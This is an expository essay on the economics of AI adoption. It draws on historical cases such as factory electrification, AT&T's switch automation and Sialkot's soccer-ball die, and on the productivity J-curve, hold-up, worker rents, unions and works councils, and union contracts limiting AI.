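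In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners who bought electric motors kept most of the shafts and belts at first. Under "group drive", each motor turned a section of the old shafting, which served a group of machines.

The large gains came with "unit drive", which put a motor on each machine. Factories no longer had to support heavy overhead shafts, so builders could make them light and single-story. Managers could arrange machines in the order they were used, and repair one department without stopping the whole plant. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) considers the extra output from the same capital and labor more important than the energy savings.

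Owners delayed building new plants mainly because their old ones still worked. They had already paid for the old plant, so they compared only its running costs with the full cost of a new one, and keeping the old one was often cheaper. Power from central stations also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914.

Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, so the cause must have been something they shared.

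Electrification coincided with other changes in the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively and tried harder to keep their workers. Investment in new plants was also high. David and Wright attribute the decade's productivity surge to the combination, so it is a poor estimate of what electrification alone would have delivered.

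A company can replace its software faster than a manufacturer can replace a factory, but it has to change more than its software.

### The productivity J-curve

Suppose ten of a firm's 100 employees spend a year cleaning up its data and redesigning its procedures around AI, and sales fall by 10 percent. Statisticians count the labor of all 100 people but don't count the new procedures as output, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent, even though the firm has produced something valuable. The next year the ten go back to their old jobs, and the procedures lift sales to 10 percent above where they started. Measured productivity jumps by 22 percent, because statisticians don't count the procedures as an input either.

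Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, show how this could distort the statistics for a whole economy. Measured productivity growth is too low while firms build up unrecorded assets and too high when they start to benefit from them. In simplified form, the accounting is

measured TFP growth ≈ true TFP growth − sᵢ(gᵢ − gₖ) + sᵤ(gᵤ − gₖ).

Here sᵢ is unrecorded investment as a share of output, and sᵤ is the share of income that comes from the unrecorded assets firms already have. The growth rates of unrecorded investment, unrecorded assets and ordinary capital are gᵢ, gᵤ and gₖ.

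Suppose unrecorded investment equals 2 percent of output and grows by 30 percent a year, while ordinary capital grows by 3 percent. If firms have few unrecorded assets so far, official productivity growth is about half a percentage point a year too low. Years later, growth in unrecorded investment has slowed to 3 percent a year, but the unrecorded assets earn 4 percent of income and still grow by 15 percent a year. The official figure is then about half a point too high.

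Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied their method to computer hardware and software and found that the true level of American TFP was 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017. The 2018 version of their paper put the gap at 11.3 percent for the end of 2004. They also found small but growing effects from AI, though they did this work years before firms began buying chatbots.

An error of half a point a year is several times larger than the entire effect Acemoglu expects from AI, so official statistics could easily miss an effect of that size. But the J-curve can also be used to excuse disappointing results, because productivity figures would look flat whether firms were building valuable hidden assets or wasting their money. Telling these apart requires evidence from inside firms.

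### AI in American manufacturing

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau surveys covering 2017 and 2021 to look for the productivity dip in factories. AI in a factory then meant machine vision, predictive maintenance and similar systems. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 22.8 percent of plants used any AI in 2021.

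Among plants with similar size, industry, equipment and management, those one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use had about 1.3 percent lower total factor productivity. In data following the same firms from 2012 to 2017, heavier AI use went with a loss of about 2 percent.

A third method estimated a productivity loss of 44 percent. It used whether the manager had named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to try to isolate plants that adopted AI because they happened to have the skills. This figure is a weak guide to the typical plant. The researchers estimate that it describes about 3 percent of plants. Only 12 percent of managers named the barrier, so the comparison group probably includes many who had never looked into AI. All three methods show a fall in productivity, but their estimates of its size differ.

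The researchers think these losses were real and came more from disruption than from bookkeeping. Plants that adopted AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Those findings also come from the shaky third method, but unrecorded assets would not explain the buildup of half-finished goods.

Firms that used AI by 2017 then grew faster than other firms through 2021 in sales, employment and output per worker. This fits the rising part of the J-curve, but the comparison overstates the gains because it covers only firms that survived.

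Most of the losses came from older plants. As they adopted AI, they dropped practices that had worked well, such as having shop-floor employees review performance figures and making sure everyone knew the production targets. The researchers estimate that dropping these practices explains roughly half of the productivity loss at plants at least 25 years old. AI seems to have displaced a low-tech way of collecting what workers knew.

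### Why AT&T took until 1978 to replace its operators

Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978. It had the money and skill to automate sooner, since it was the largest American company for most of that time and made its own equipment.

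Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, explain the first 30 years of AT&T's delay in automating call switching mainly by how much other work depended on the operators. An operator connected two callers by plugging in a wire, but she also timed the call, wrote the billing ticket and helped people who had the wrong number. If a machine only connected calls, AT&T had to find another way to do the rest.

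Even telephone numbers had to change. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, and nobody could dial a name. AT&T printed letters next to the digits on the dial so that callers could spell the start of the name. The company also had to rewire exchanges, issue new telephones and directories, teach the public to dial, and get regulators to approve new prices.

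That explains the wait until 1919 better than the 59 years that followed. For the later period, Feigenbaum and Gross point to the economics of small towns. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, and 45,000 subscribers make more than a billion pairs. So operators struggled in big cities, while a few could serve a small town cheaply. Dial telephones made up 32 percent of AT&T's system in 1930 and 60 percent in 1940. AT&T converted the rest as switches improved and towns grew.

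Task-based models usually treat each task as independent of the others. Machines could connect telephone calls, a single narrow task, decades before AT&T could profit from using them. An AI agent that handles insurance claims better than a person may face the same problem if the auditors, the payment system and the appeals office all require a form signed by a claims handler.

AT&T was a regulated monopoly, and a company with strong rivals might have moved faster. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulation in some ways rewarded investment in equipment. But AT&T also had unusually little to fear from moving slowly.

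### The soccer-ball makers who turned down a better die

AT&T's managers wanted automation but struggled to make it work. In Sialkot, Pakistan, most firms did not use a technology that worked and required almost no reorganization.

Sialkot's factories produce about 30 million soccer balls a year. A standard ball has 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons, which workers cut from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, designed a die that cuts more pentagons from each sheet. The new die reduced the cost of leather per pentagon by at least 6.76 percent and total costs by about 1 percent, in an industry with profit margins of 8 percent.

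In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms. They expected quick adoption and planned to study how the idea spread to other firms. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had used it to make more than 1,000 balls.

When asked why they had not adopted the new die, owners most often mentioned resistance from their employees. More than 90 percent of firms paid cutters by the piece. The die slowed cutters down, at least while they learned to use it, and a cutter who works 10 percent slower at the same piece rate earns 10 percent less. The owner kept all the savings on leather, so some cutters told owners that the die was no good. One large firm outside the group bought 40 of the dies, and it paid its workers a monthly salary plus a bonus.

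In September 2013 the researchers ran a second experiment with the 31 firms still in business. They reminded both groups of the die's benefits. In one group they also explained the pay problem to the owner and offered a cutter $150 and a printer $120, about a month's earnings, for showing the owner that they could use the die. Each group had 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 with the offer adopted it, and none of the 13 in the other group did.

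The die saved a typical firm about $413 a month, so an owner could have made the same payments and recovered the money in three weeks. The researchers suggest that owners either hadn't thought of this or found it too much trouble to change how they paid people.

The sample is small, though the effect holds up in statistical tests suited to small samples. The offer also came with an explanation, so it is hard to be sure how much of the effect came from the money alone. The researchers argue that drawing attention to the die would not have been enough.

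Workers obstructed the die over a pay cut that may have been only temporary, even though nobody stood to lose a job. They could obstruct it because the owner depended on them to find out whether it worked. A month's pay would hardly win over an employee who expects AI to take the whole job, and what would win that employee over depends on bargaining power.

### What users decide a technology is for

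The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker asked who decides what a machine is for, whereas economists mostly ask when a firm will adopt it. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), they studied the early bicycle, which had a huge front wheel. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and risky and let them show off their skill, but many women and older riders considered it unsafe.

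Because users wanted such different things, manufacturers tried many designs. The air-filled tire helped narrow the range. Its promoters offered it as a cure for vibration, and racing cyclists mocked it until riders who used it started winning. Low-wheeled bicycles with air tires then suited both groups, and most other designs disappeared. Pinch and Bijker call this process closure, in which the groups that matter come to agree on what the thing is and people forget that it could have turned out differently.

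A hospital could treat a diagnostic AI as a second opinion, a training aid for junior doctors or a replacement for some of them. Modelers who estimate the share of tasks affected from what AI can do assume that this choice has already been made.

Social construction is better at explaining the past than at forecasting, since a sociologist can describe almost any outcome as an agreement between groups. It can also make users sound freer than they are, since no agreement among cyclists would have made the high-wheel bicycle safe. In *Duality of Technology*, Orlikowski criticized researchers for focusing on some aspects of technology and neglecting others, a criticism that applies to both economists and sociologists.

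Stephen Barley's 1986 study, *Technology as an occasion for structuring*, provides firmer evidence because it compares two radiology departments that started using identical CT scanners. Barley observed both departments, which he named Urban and Suburban. Radiologists traditionally gave the orders, and technologists ran the equipment.

At Suburban, technologists who had used such scanners before often knew more about them than the radiologists did. The radiologists were embarrassed to ask them questions and gradually left them to run the scanner day to day. At Urban, radiologists who knew the scanner closely directed inexperienced technologists, who depended on them for much longer. Technologists gained some independence at both hospitals, but far more at Suburban.

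Barley's study covered only two departments, so it can't show how common such differences are. *Same technology, different outcome* (Hunter, 2010) describes it as the seminal study in a line of research on very similar organizations that adopted the same technology with very different results. If that pattern holds for AI, the automation share depends partly on who knew what, and who gave orders to whom, when the system arrived.

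### How workers and managers use, hide and block AI

Most field studies of AI at work cover chatbots and writing assistants, which do much less than the agents of late 2026. These studies are still useful because they show what people do when they get a new tool and nobody changes anything else.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 firms, in which randomly chosen workers received an AI tool inside their email, meeting and writing software. Four in five of them used it, and in the second half of the six-month trial those who did spent two fewer hours a week on email. The researchers found no sign that workers' mix of tasks had changed. Because workers can speed up their own email but can't reorganize their department, this looks a lot like group drive, in which factories used electric motors to turn their existing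 shafts and largely kept their old layout.

Employers influence even this kind of use. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations well suited to chatbots. Where employers encouraged chatbots, 83 percent of workers used them, compared with 47 percent elsewhere. Some of that gap may exist because employers encourage chatbots where they are most useful. But in an earlier survey by the same economists, workers often said their employer's restrictions kept them from using ChatGPT.

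Employees also have reasons to hide their use of AI. In four experiments reported in *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (2025), Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll found that people expected others to think them lazier and less competent for using AI, and were less willing to tell a manager about it. Participants did judge AI users more harshly.

The same worry can lead workers to use AI less. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, another 2025 paper, the economist David Almog hired remote workers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. Those who knew that an evaluator would see how much they relied on the AI followed its recommendations less often and sorted the images less accurately.

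Some workers overrule AI. In a 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and so missed much of the benefit.

None of this would show up clearly in a survey of managers. When McElheran and her coauthors asked plant managers in 2021 what prevented or delayed AI, 43 percent named cost, 28 percent had trouble finding a use for it, and only 9 percent blamed employees' attitudes. But a manager will tick "cost" after hearing from the staff that a tool isn't worth the money, which is the kind of advice the cutters in Sialkot gave their firms' owners.

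As agents become more capable, workers have more to gain from hiding the time they save and more to fear if their manager finds out. An employee can quietly keep two hours saved each week, but one whose agent finishes a week's work overnight has much more to hide.

### Fixed cost, delay or lower gain

These cases would change different parts of a growth model.

| Mechanism | Form it would take | Quantity |
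|---|---|---|
| Redesigning procedures, data and buildings | Fixed cost that a firm pays once | Diffusion share, through which firms adopt |
| Old equipment and methods that still work | Delay | Path of the diffusion share |
| Disruption while people learn | Low or negative gain at first | Gain per task |
| Employees who lose from a change and control what the owner knows | Lower chance of adopting each year | Slope of the diffusion curve |
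| Tools added to unchanged workflows | Permanently lower gain | Gain per task |
| Users settling what AI is for, and who runs it | Different starting assumptions | Affected task share; automation share |

Fixed costs favor large firms. If reorganizing around AI costs any firm $1 million and then saves 5 percent of its annual wage bill, a firm with a wage bill of $40 million recovers the cost in six months, while one with a wage bill of $2 million needs ten years. If better AI doubles the saving, the small firm still needs five years. Reorganization is usually cheaper in a small firm, so the real gap is smaller, but the pattern resembles AT&T's, where the switch became profitable in Chicago long before it did in a village.

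A delay in adoption affects a forecast for a particular year much more than a long-run forecast. If adoption in the substantial scenario of Korinek and his coauthors stalled for two years and then resumed along the same curve, the diffusion share at the start of 2030 would be 19 percent instead of 40, and the TFP gain from the short formula would be about 1.5 percent instead of 3.2. By the late 2030s, the two paths would be nearly the same.

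Early losses matter most when adoption is fast, because a larger share of users are beginners. On the substantial scenario's adoption curve, about 28 percent of the work done with AI at the start of 2030 would be in its first year. If a first year with AI raises costs by 10 percent before the usual gain of 0.45 arrives, the average gain per task is about 0.30 and TFP rises by 2.1 percent. The 10 percent is invented, and the factory studies' results differ too much to supply a better figure.

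The scenarios already allow for slow adoption, so applying all of these corrections would count part of the delay twice. The early losses and the missing reorganization affect the gain per task, where the scenarios leave more room for correction.

### Could new firms replace the slow ones?

All of this might matter little if new companies built around AI can take customers from the old ones, a process economists call creative destruction, after Joseph Schumpeter. A startup has no overhead shafts to tear out or piece rates to renegotiate, and its employees joined knowing how it works.

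The manufacturing data partly support this idea. Because older plants suffered most of the early losses, McElheran and colleagues suggest that AI could eventually make industries less concentrated. Among younger plants, AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2 percent higher growth in output per worker from 2017 to 2021. Firms that planned to grow through new products and markets also lost less at first, but firms that focused on cutting costs did not.

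In the American telephone industry, newcomers were right about automatic switching but mostly lost to AT&T. After the original Bell patents expired in 1894, thousands of independent companies entered the market, and some installed Strowger's automatic switches well before AT&T did. AT&T studied their installations, bought many of the companies and refused to connect others to its network. By 1932 it served nearly 80 percent of American telephones.

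Telephone networks favor size more than most businesses do, since a telephone is worth little if it can't reach most other people. But incumbents in other industries can also copy new methods. Henry Ford publicized his assembly methods, and they spread quickly through American manufacturing in the 1920s. Large firms also have an advantage because what one site learns can help the others. McElheran and her coauthors found productivity gains even at plants that didn't use AI but belonged to firms that used it elsewhere.

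Replacement also takes time. Suppose AI-based newcomers have 1 percent of an industry's sales. To reach half, the ratio of their sales to everyone else's has to grow 99-fold. That takes between six and seven years if the ratio doubles every year, which would be extraordinary for a whole industry, and almost 14 years if it grows by 40 percent a year. Agents could speed this up by letting a company grow without hiring many people, but they can't get it a banking charter or a hospital license, and public agencies have no competitors to replace them.

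Still, newcomers raise average AI use before they displace established firms. If established firms use AI for 20 percent of the affected work and newcomers for 90 percent, newcomers with a tenth of the work raise the diffusion share from 20 to 27 percent. The effect should come first in businesses such as software, translation and bookkeeping, where customers can switch suppliers in days. It may be larger than the newcomers' own share suggests, because losing a big customer gives the owner of an established firm a strong reason to find out what the staff really think of the new tool.

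## How workers' bargaining power affects automation

The cutters in Sialkot resisted the new die quietly. Workers also defend their interests openly, through unions, elected representatives and threats to strike or quit. They have more bargaining power when they can get more of what they and their employer produce together.

People often assume that strong workers slow automation. Sometimes they do, but a well-paid worker is also a more tempting one to replace.

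### How bargaining can deter an investment

Suppose a machine costs 6 and lets a firm and its workers produce 10 more. Both sides could gain, since 4 is left after paying for the machine. But the workers negotiate their pay after the firm has bought the machine and can't get its money back, so they bargain over the whole 10. If they can claim half, the firm receives 5 for a machine that cost 6. A firm that expects this will buy the machine only if the workers can claim no more than 40 percent.

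Economists call this the hold-up problem. Grout's *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts* (1984) applies it to unions. In the model, a firm that can't sign a binding contract with its union behaves as if machines cost more than their price, and the difference grows with the union's power. In the example, a firm whose workers can claim half of what the machine produces won't buy it unless it produces 12, as if the price were 12 instead of 6.

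The union can also lose from having more bargaining power. Workers who can claim 40 percent receive 4, but if they can claim 50 percent, the firm never buys the machine and they receive nothing. Grout found a similar threshold, beyond which more power leaves a union worse off.

The problem shrinks if the firm can get some of its money back. If it could resell the machine for 4, the workers could bargain only over the other 6, and the firm would buy even if they claimed half. IZA World of Labor's *Unions and investment in intangible capital* likens hold-up to a tax on the returns to investment that is heaviest in industries where firms can't recover what they spend.

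A company that rents AI by the month has little rental spending at risk from hold-up, because it can cancel. Its complementary investments are at risk because it can't resell them.

Hold-up also requires that the firm still need its workers. They can demand part of the gains from an AI tool that assists them, but not from one that has replaced them. Fear of hold-up should therefore deter firms more from investing in tools that assist workers than from investing in tools that replace them, which would raise the automation share.

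### How high pay can attract a machine

Suppose a worker earns 30 but could earn only 20 elsewhere, so 10 of the wage is a rent. A machine can do the job for 25, so the firm automates and saves 5. The worker moves to a job that pays 20 and loses 10. Together, the firm and the worker are 5 worse off, because the machine costs 25 and frees someone whose work is worth 20 elsewhere. If the wage had been 20, the firm would have kept the worker.

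This mistake would enter the formula for AI's effect on productivity through the gain per task. A modeler using the firm's books would see the cost of the job fall from 30 to 25, a gain of 0.18 in logarithms. But the worker's time was worth only 20, so the true cost rose from 20 to 25, a loss of 0.22.

Unions are one source of rents. Others include professional licenses and employers who pay extra so that people work hard and stay. Higher pay for a rare skill or a dangerous job is not a rent.

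### Bargaining over jobs as well as pay

In both examples, workers bargain only over pay and the employer alone decides whether to buy the machine. A union that also bargains over jobs can get a better result for both sides.

The worker who earns 30 could earn 20 elsewhere, and the machine would cost 25, so the firm and the worker would both prefer any wage between 20 and 25 to automation. If the machine cost only 15, the firm would save 15 by automating and could pay the worker 12 to leave, more than the 10 the worker would lose. Under this kind of bargaining, the firm automates only when the machine costs less than 20, which is also when automation benefits society.

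Hold-up is harder to fix, because the two sides must agree before the firm buys the machine and keep to the agreement afterward. If the workers could commit to taking only 2 of the 10, the firm would make a profit of 2 and buy the machine. The workers might ask for guaranteed jobs in return.

In 1960, the dockworkers' union on the American Pacific coast agreed to let employers mechanize the loading of ships. In return, employers promised not to lay off registered longshoremen and paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings.

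In *Globalization and Union Opposition to Technological Change*, Lommerud, Meland and Straume show that a union has good reason to oppose labor-saving technology if its members care more about jobs than pay and if cheaper production would create little extra work. Parker (2022), in *Adapt or Resist?*, compares American unions between 1950 and 1975 and argues that a union's response to such technology depends on how many different occupations it represents. A union that represents a single craft has no other jobs to offer its members when that craft disappears.

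Some losses also fall outside the firm, where its union can't bargain over them. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each firm keeps everything it saves by automating but bears only a small part of the loss in sales when its former workers spend less. The firms therefore automate so much that both workers and owners lose.

### Evidence that firms automate highly paid jobs

Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for lost rents in American wages between 1980 and 2016 in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2025). They divided the workforce into 500 groups by characteristics such as education, age and sex, and estimated the share of each group's tasks that machines had taken over. If firms automate the jobs with the largest rents first, the better-paid members of an affected group should lose most, because the worst-paid had no rent to lose.

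For every 10 percentage points of a group of workers' tasks that machines took over, pay fell by about 16 percent among the group's lower-paid members and by 25 to 30 percent among those between its 70th and 90th percentiles of pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the automated jobs had paid about 35 percent more than the workers could earn elsewhere.

Losing these jobs also reduced output. If a firm has to pay a wage of 30, it hires only as long as one more worker produces at least 30. When that worker moves to a job that pays 20, output falls by about 10. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that the cost savings from automation raised American TFP by 3 percent over the 36 years, and that such losses canceled 60 to 90 percent of the gain.

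The result depends on strong assumptions. The paper treats the extra pay attached to each job as fixed, so workers can't save a job by accepting less, and it notes that its argument doesn't apply where unions and firms bargain efficiently over jobs. It also assumes that firms automated only routine tasks. Because extra pay has many sources, the result is evidence about high pay in general more than about unions.

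Still, the estimate gives a rough idea of how much AI forecasts could be leaving out. A premium of 35 percent means about 26 cents of every dollar in wages is rent. If the same is true of the work AI takes over, forecasts overstate the gain per task on that work by about 0.26. Work that AI only assists needs no correction, because nobody loses a job. Applying this correction to the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues gives the following results.

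| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP gain from the short formula | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| TFP gain after subtracting lost rents | 0.4% | 1.8% | 10.2% |

The correction removes more than 40 percent of the gain in the first two scenarios and less than 30 percent in the extreme one, where AI is cheap enough to save much more than the rent. It's uncertain whether office workers in 2030 will earn rents as large as factory workers and clerks did in 1980, although Acemoglu and Restrepo found similar rates of loss among people with and without college degrees.

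High wages also affect what engineers invent. Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *Induced Automation Innovation*, followed 3,236 firms that patented automation machinery between 1997 and 2011. They used wages in 41 countries to estimate what each firm's customers paid their workers. When low-skill wages rose by 1 percent, the firms later filed 2 to 5 percent more automation patents, while their patents on other machinery didn't respond.

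German labor reforms between 2003 and 2005 made low-skill workers cheaper to employ. As a result, foreign firms that depended more on the German market patented fewer automation technologies.

Higher pay for low-skilled workers increased automation patents, while higher pay for skilled workers reduced them by about as much, probably because factories need skilled people to run automated machines. AI does much of the skilled work itself, so high salaries for lawyers and programmers may well encourage automation instead.

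### Evidence on unions, works councils and company boards

*Trade Unions and the Process of Technological Change* (Kostøl and Svarstad, 2023) estimates the effects of unions from changes in the tax rules for union members that shifted how many people joined. In data on all Norwegian workplaces from 2000 to 2014, stronger unions raised the pay of workers in routine jobs relative to others, and employers responded by wanting relatively fewer of them. Unions also affected the demand for routine workers in ways that wages didn't explain, which suggests that some unions bargain directly over jobs.

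Employees elect German works councils, which can resist dismissals but have very little power over pay because they have no right to negotiate wages. In 2015, about 41 percent of German workers had one at their workplace. In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) followed production workers through their plant's first purchase of robots and compared them with similar workers at plants that bought none. They then compared the effect of robots on workers with and without a works council.

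Works councils raised the chance that a worker stayed at the plant by about 4 percentage points. Workers in routine manual jobs also earned about 3.5 percent more than they would have without a council, because the councils prevented pay cuts. The protection mattered mainly where employers could easily find replacements, since firms elsewhere kept their workers anyway.

The councils don't seem to have reduced robot adoption. Plants with councils were as likely as other plants to adopt robots and used as many per worker, but they chose more of the large, highly productive kind that work behind a fence. Their share of staff in training was about 5 percentage points higher than at other plants before the robots arrived, and about 15 points higher while they were arriving. Their output per worker was somewhat higher beforehand and about 30 percent higher afterward.

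Findeisen and colleagues suggest that a firm that can't easily dismiss people has less reason to buy a robot that barely pays for itself. If so, worker representation would raise the gain per task and leave the diffusion share about the same. But the comparisons cover fewer than 200 robot-using plants, and well-run plants may simply be more likely to have a works council.

*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) uses a better natural experiment. German law gave workers a third of the seats on the supervisory boards of many companies. In August 1994, a reform abolished this requirement for newly founded stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. The paper compares companies founded shortly before and after that date. Those with workers on the board had more capital and about the same wages, whereas they should have invested less if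 hold-up were a serious problem.

With a third of the seats, workers could see the company's plans and argue about them but couldn't outvote the shareholders. The German evidence is therefore about giving workers a say, and we can learn little from it about unions that can take much of the return on an investment. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, reviewed 147 studies of unions and concluded that powerful ones have led companies to cut research and long-lived investment, as the hold-up model predicts.

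*Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (2022) found that, among more than 20,000 European workplaces, those with employee representation used more robots and digital tools. Like most such comparisons, this one can't easily separate the effect of representation from other differences between workplaces with and without it.

Protecting current employees can shift job losses to people who don't have a job yet. Huetsch found that employment fell faster where workers exposed to automation belonged to unions, especially among the young. Huetsch attributes this to employers who start shrinking their workforce before the machines arrive because they can't easily dismiss people later. *Robots and Unions* (Haapanala, Marx and Parolin, 2022) reports a similar pattern in 28 democracies from 1998 to 2019, with young and less educated workers losing more industrial jobs where unions were strong.

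### What unions have won on automation and AI

Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts have won the strictest limits on automation. Their union closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024, and in February 2025 its members ratified a contract that runs until September 2030. The contract raises wages by 62 percent over six years and keeps an earlier ban on fully automated equipment. Ports can bring in semi-automated cranes only if they add union jobs.

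That contract's 62 percent raise makes automation much more attractive to employers, but its ban stops them from automating. When the contract expires, employers will have a stronger reason than before to fight the ban.

Screenwriters and actors negotiated their first rules on AI after long strikes in 2023. Under the writers' contract, studios couldn't treat AI as a writer or require writers to use it, and they had to tell writers when material they gave them came from AI. The contract left open whether studios could train AI on scripts. Actors won the right to consent to digital replicas of themselves and to be paid for them, but studios could still create wholly synthetic performers if they notified the union and bargained over it.

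Video-game performers stopped work for almost 11 months over similar questions. Their 2025 contract also lets them suspend consent for new uses of their digital replicas during a strike. Without that clause, employers could have kept using a striking actor's replica to produce new material.

The main dispute in the car industry is about robots that companies have not yet installed. Hyundai announced in January 2026 that it would use humanoid robots made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, starting at its plant in Georgia in 2028. Its Korean union replied that no robot would enter a factory without the union's agreement. The union has no members in Georgia, which shows how a company with plants in several countries can introduce robots first where workers have the least bargaining power.

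Nurses have mostly based their arguments about AI on patient safety. In 2024, National Nurses United declared its opposition to "unproven or unsafe AI in clinical settings", according to the Roosevelt Institute's *How Organized Workers Are Shaping AI Usage*. Nearly 15,000 nurses went on strike at three private hospital systems in New York City in January 2026, mainly over benefits, staffing and violence at work. When the strike ended in February, their union listed safeguards on AI among its gains.

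The Roosevelt Institute also reports that journalists have demanded human oversight of any AI-written work that news organizations publish. Contract clauses on AI can be enforced. In late 2025, an arbitrator ruled that the news organization Politico had broken its union contract in the way it introduced AI tools.

Apart from the dockworkers, these unions have mostly won requirements for notice, consent and human oversight, which slow adoption somewhat but rarely set the number of jobs. Only about 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and most office workers, whose tasks AI affects most, do not. Union contracts alone are therefore unlikely to change the US diffusion share by much before 2030. They could matter far more in countries where unions negotiate for whole industries.

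### Who decides whether machines replace or assist workers

The discussion so far covers whether a firm will buy a given machine, but someone also chose what kind of machine to build.

After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to automate machine tools, which cut metal into parts. One was record-playback, which General Electric built in 1946 and 1947. A skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them. The other was numerical control, in which an engineer in an office described the part mathematically and a program turned the description into cutting instructions.

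Industry chose numerical control, although it was expensive and at first performed poorly. The US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked on it throughout the 1950s, and the military spent $62 million on development alone. The historian David Noble argued in *Social Choice in Machine Design* that technical merit can't explain the choice. Record-playback left the knowledge of how to make a part with the machinist, who could also decide how fast to work. Numerical control offered a way to move that knowledge to the office, where managers could control it.

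Noble found an exception at the Kongsberg weapons factory in Norway, where the union won machinists the right to edit the programs, which many American managers didn't allow. As with the CT scanners in Barley's two hospitals, workers with similar equipment had more or less control depending on the rules for using it.

*Power and Progress* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2023) argues that higher productivity raises wages only if the technology makes workers more useful, for example by giving them new tasks, and workers have enough power to claim part of the gain. It also argues that when a narrow group of owners and engineers decides which technology to use, they tend to choose tools that replace people. The book contrasts the early decades of British industrialization, when output rose and most wages barely moved, with the decades after 1945, when unions were strong and pay grew along with productivity.

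Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto (2026) contend in *Last Place in the AI-First Economy* that the AI industry's plans depend on displacing workers while it strengthens its own power.

Many economists would explain the same history by cost and feasibility. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complex curves, and a machinist who couldn't cut such a shape accurately by hand couldn't record it either. Numerical control also remained rare until cheap microprocessors arrived in the 1970s, though managers may have wanted it earlier.

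Keefe (1991), in *Do Unions Influence the Diffusion of Technology?*, found no direct effect of unions on the use of seven manufacturing technologies in the American machinery industry in 1983. Unionized plants did use more of them, but only because they were larger and ran more shifts. This counts against the idea that managers bought advanced tools mainly to get around strong machinists, because unionized plants should then have used more of them than similar non-union plants.

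Cost and bargaining power are hard to separate, though, because wages are part of the cost. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Acemoglu treats only 23 percent of the tasks exposed to AI as profitable to automate, while the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use 50 percent. Either figure would rise if workers won higher pay and fall if they accepted less.

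Directed technical change is the idea that inventors develop whichever technology is most profitable. The patents that Hémous and colleagues studied are good evidence for it, and they suggest that worker power has a more complicated effect than Acemoglu and Johnson's history implies. A union that raises pay but has no say over technology makes replacing workers more profitable, so inventors work on that, whereas if the union can block replacement, technology that assists workers becomes the better investment. The automation share in a growth model would then depend as much on what workers can bargain about as on how strong they are.

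A factory that bought numerically controlled machine tools couldn't easily convert them to record-playback, but a company can use the same AI model to help its claims handlers this year and replace them next year. Workers therefore have less to gain from influencing the design of AI and more from contracts on how employers use it, though they may have to renegotiate those contracts as models improve.

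### Does bargaining power or AI determine how workers fare?

The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank with close ties to unions, thinks the debate about AI and jobs is mostly a distraction. Its paper *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Bivens and Zipperer 2024) argues that technology determines how fast the economy grows, while policy and institutions determine who benefits. It attributes weak wage growth since 1979 to the decline of unions, a low minimum wage and long periods of high unemployment.

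Their best example is the late 1990s, when the internet spread and productivity growth jumped, but wages still rose for most workers because unemployment was low enough that employers had to compete for them. Between 1980 and 2025, productivity rose by more than 90 percent and hourly pay by only 33 percent, according to the institute's figures in *US workers' share of GDP at an all-time low* (McGeever 2026). If technology alone explained that gap, the gap should have widened most when technology advanced fastest.

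The Economic Policy Institute hadn't changed its position by May 2026, when Bivens and Zipperer took part in a webinar on AI policy. In its published notes, the institute described its level of alarm as "pretty low" and recommended easier union organizing, better social insurance and low unemployment over most laws aimed specifically at AI (Economic Policy Institute, 2026).

Acemoglu and Restrepo's results are hard to reconcile with this view of the past. They attribute 52 percent of the rise in wage inequality between groups since 1980 to automation, and only about a fifth of that to lost rents. The rest of automation's effect would have occurred even if nobody had bargaining power. But their model doesn't measure the separate effect of union decline, so automation and union decline could both have been large causes.

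A more serious objection for the future is that AI itself weakens workers' bargaining position. The worker in the earlier example earns 30 and could earn 20 elsewhere. If the job brings in 40 for the firm and no machine can do it, the firm and the worker have 20 to divide, and an even split gives a wage of 30. If AI can do the job for 25, the firm can make a profit of 15 without the worker. That leaves only 5 to divide (40 minus 15 minus 20), and an even split gives a wage of 22.50.

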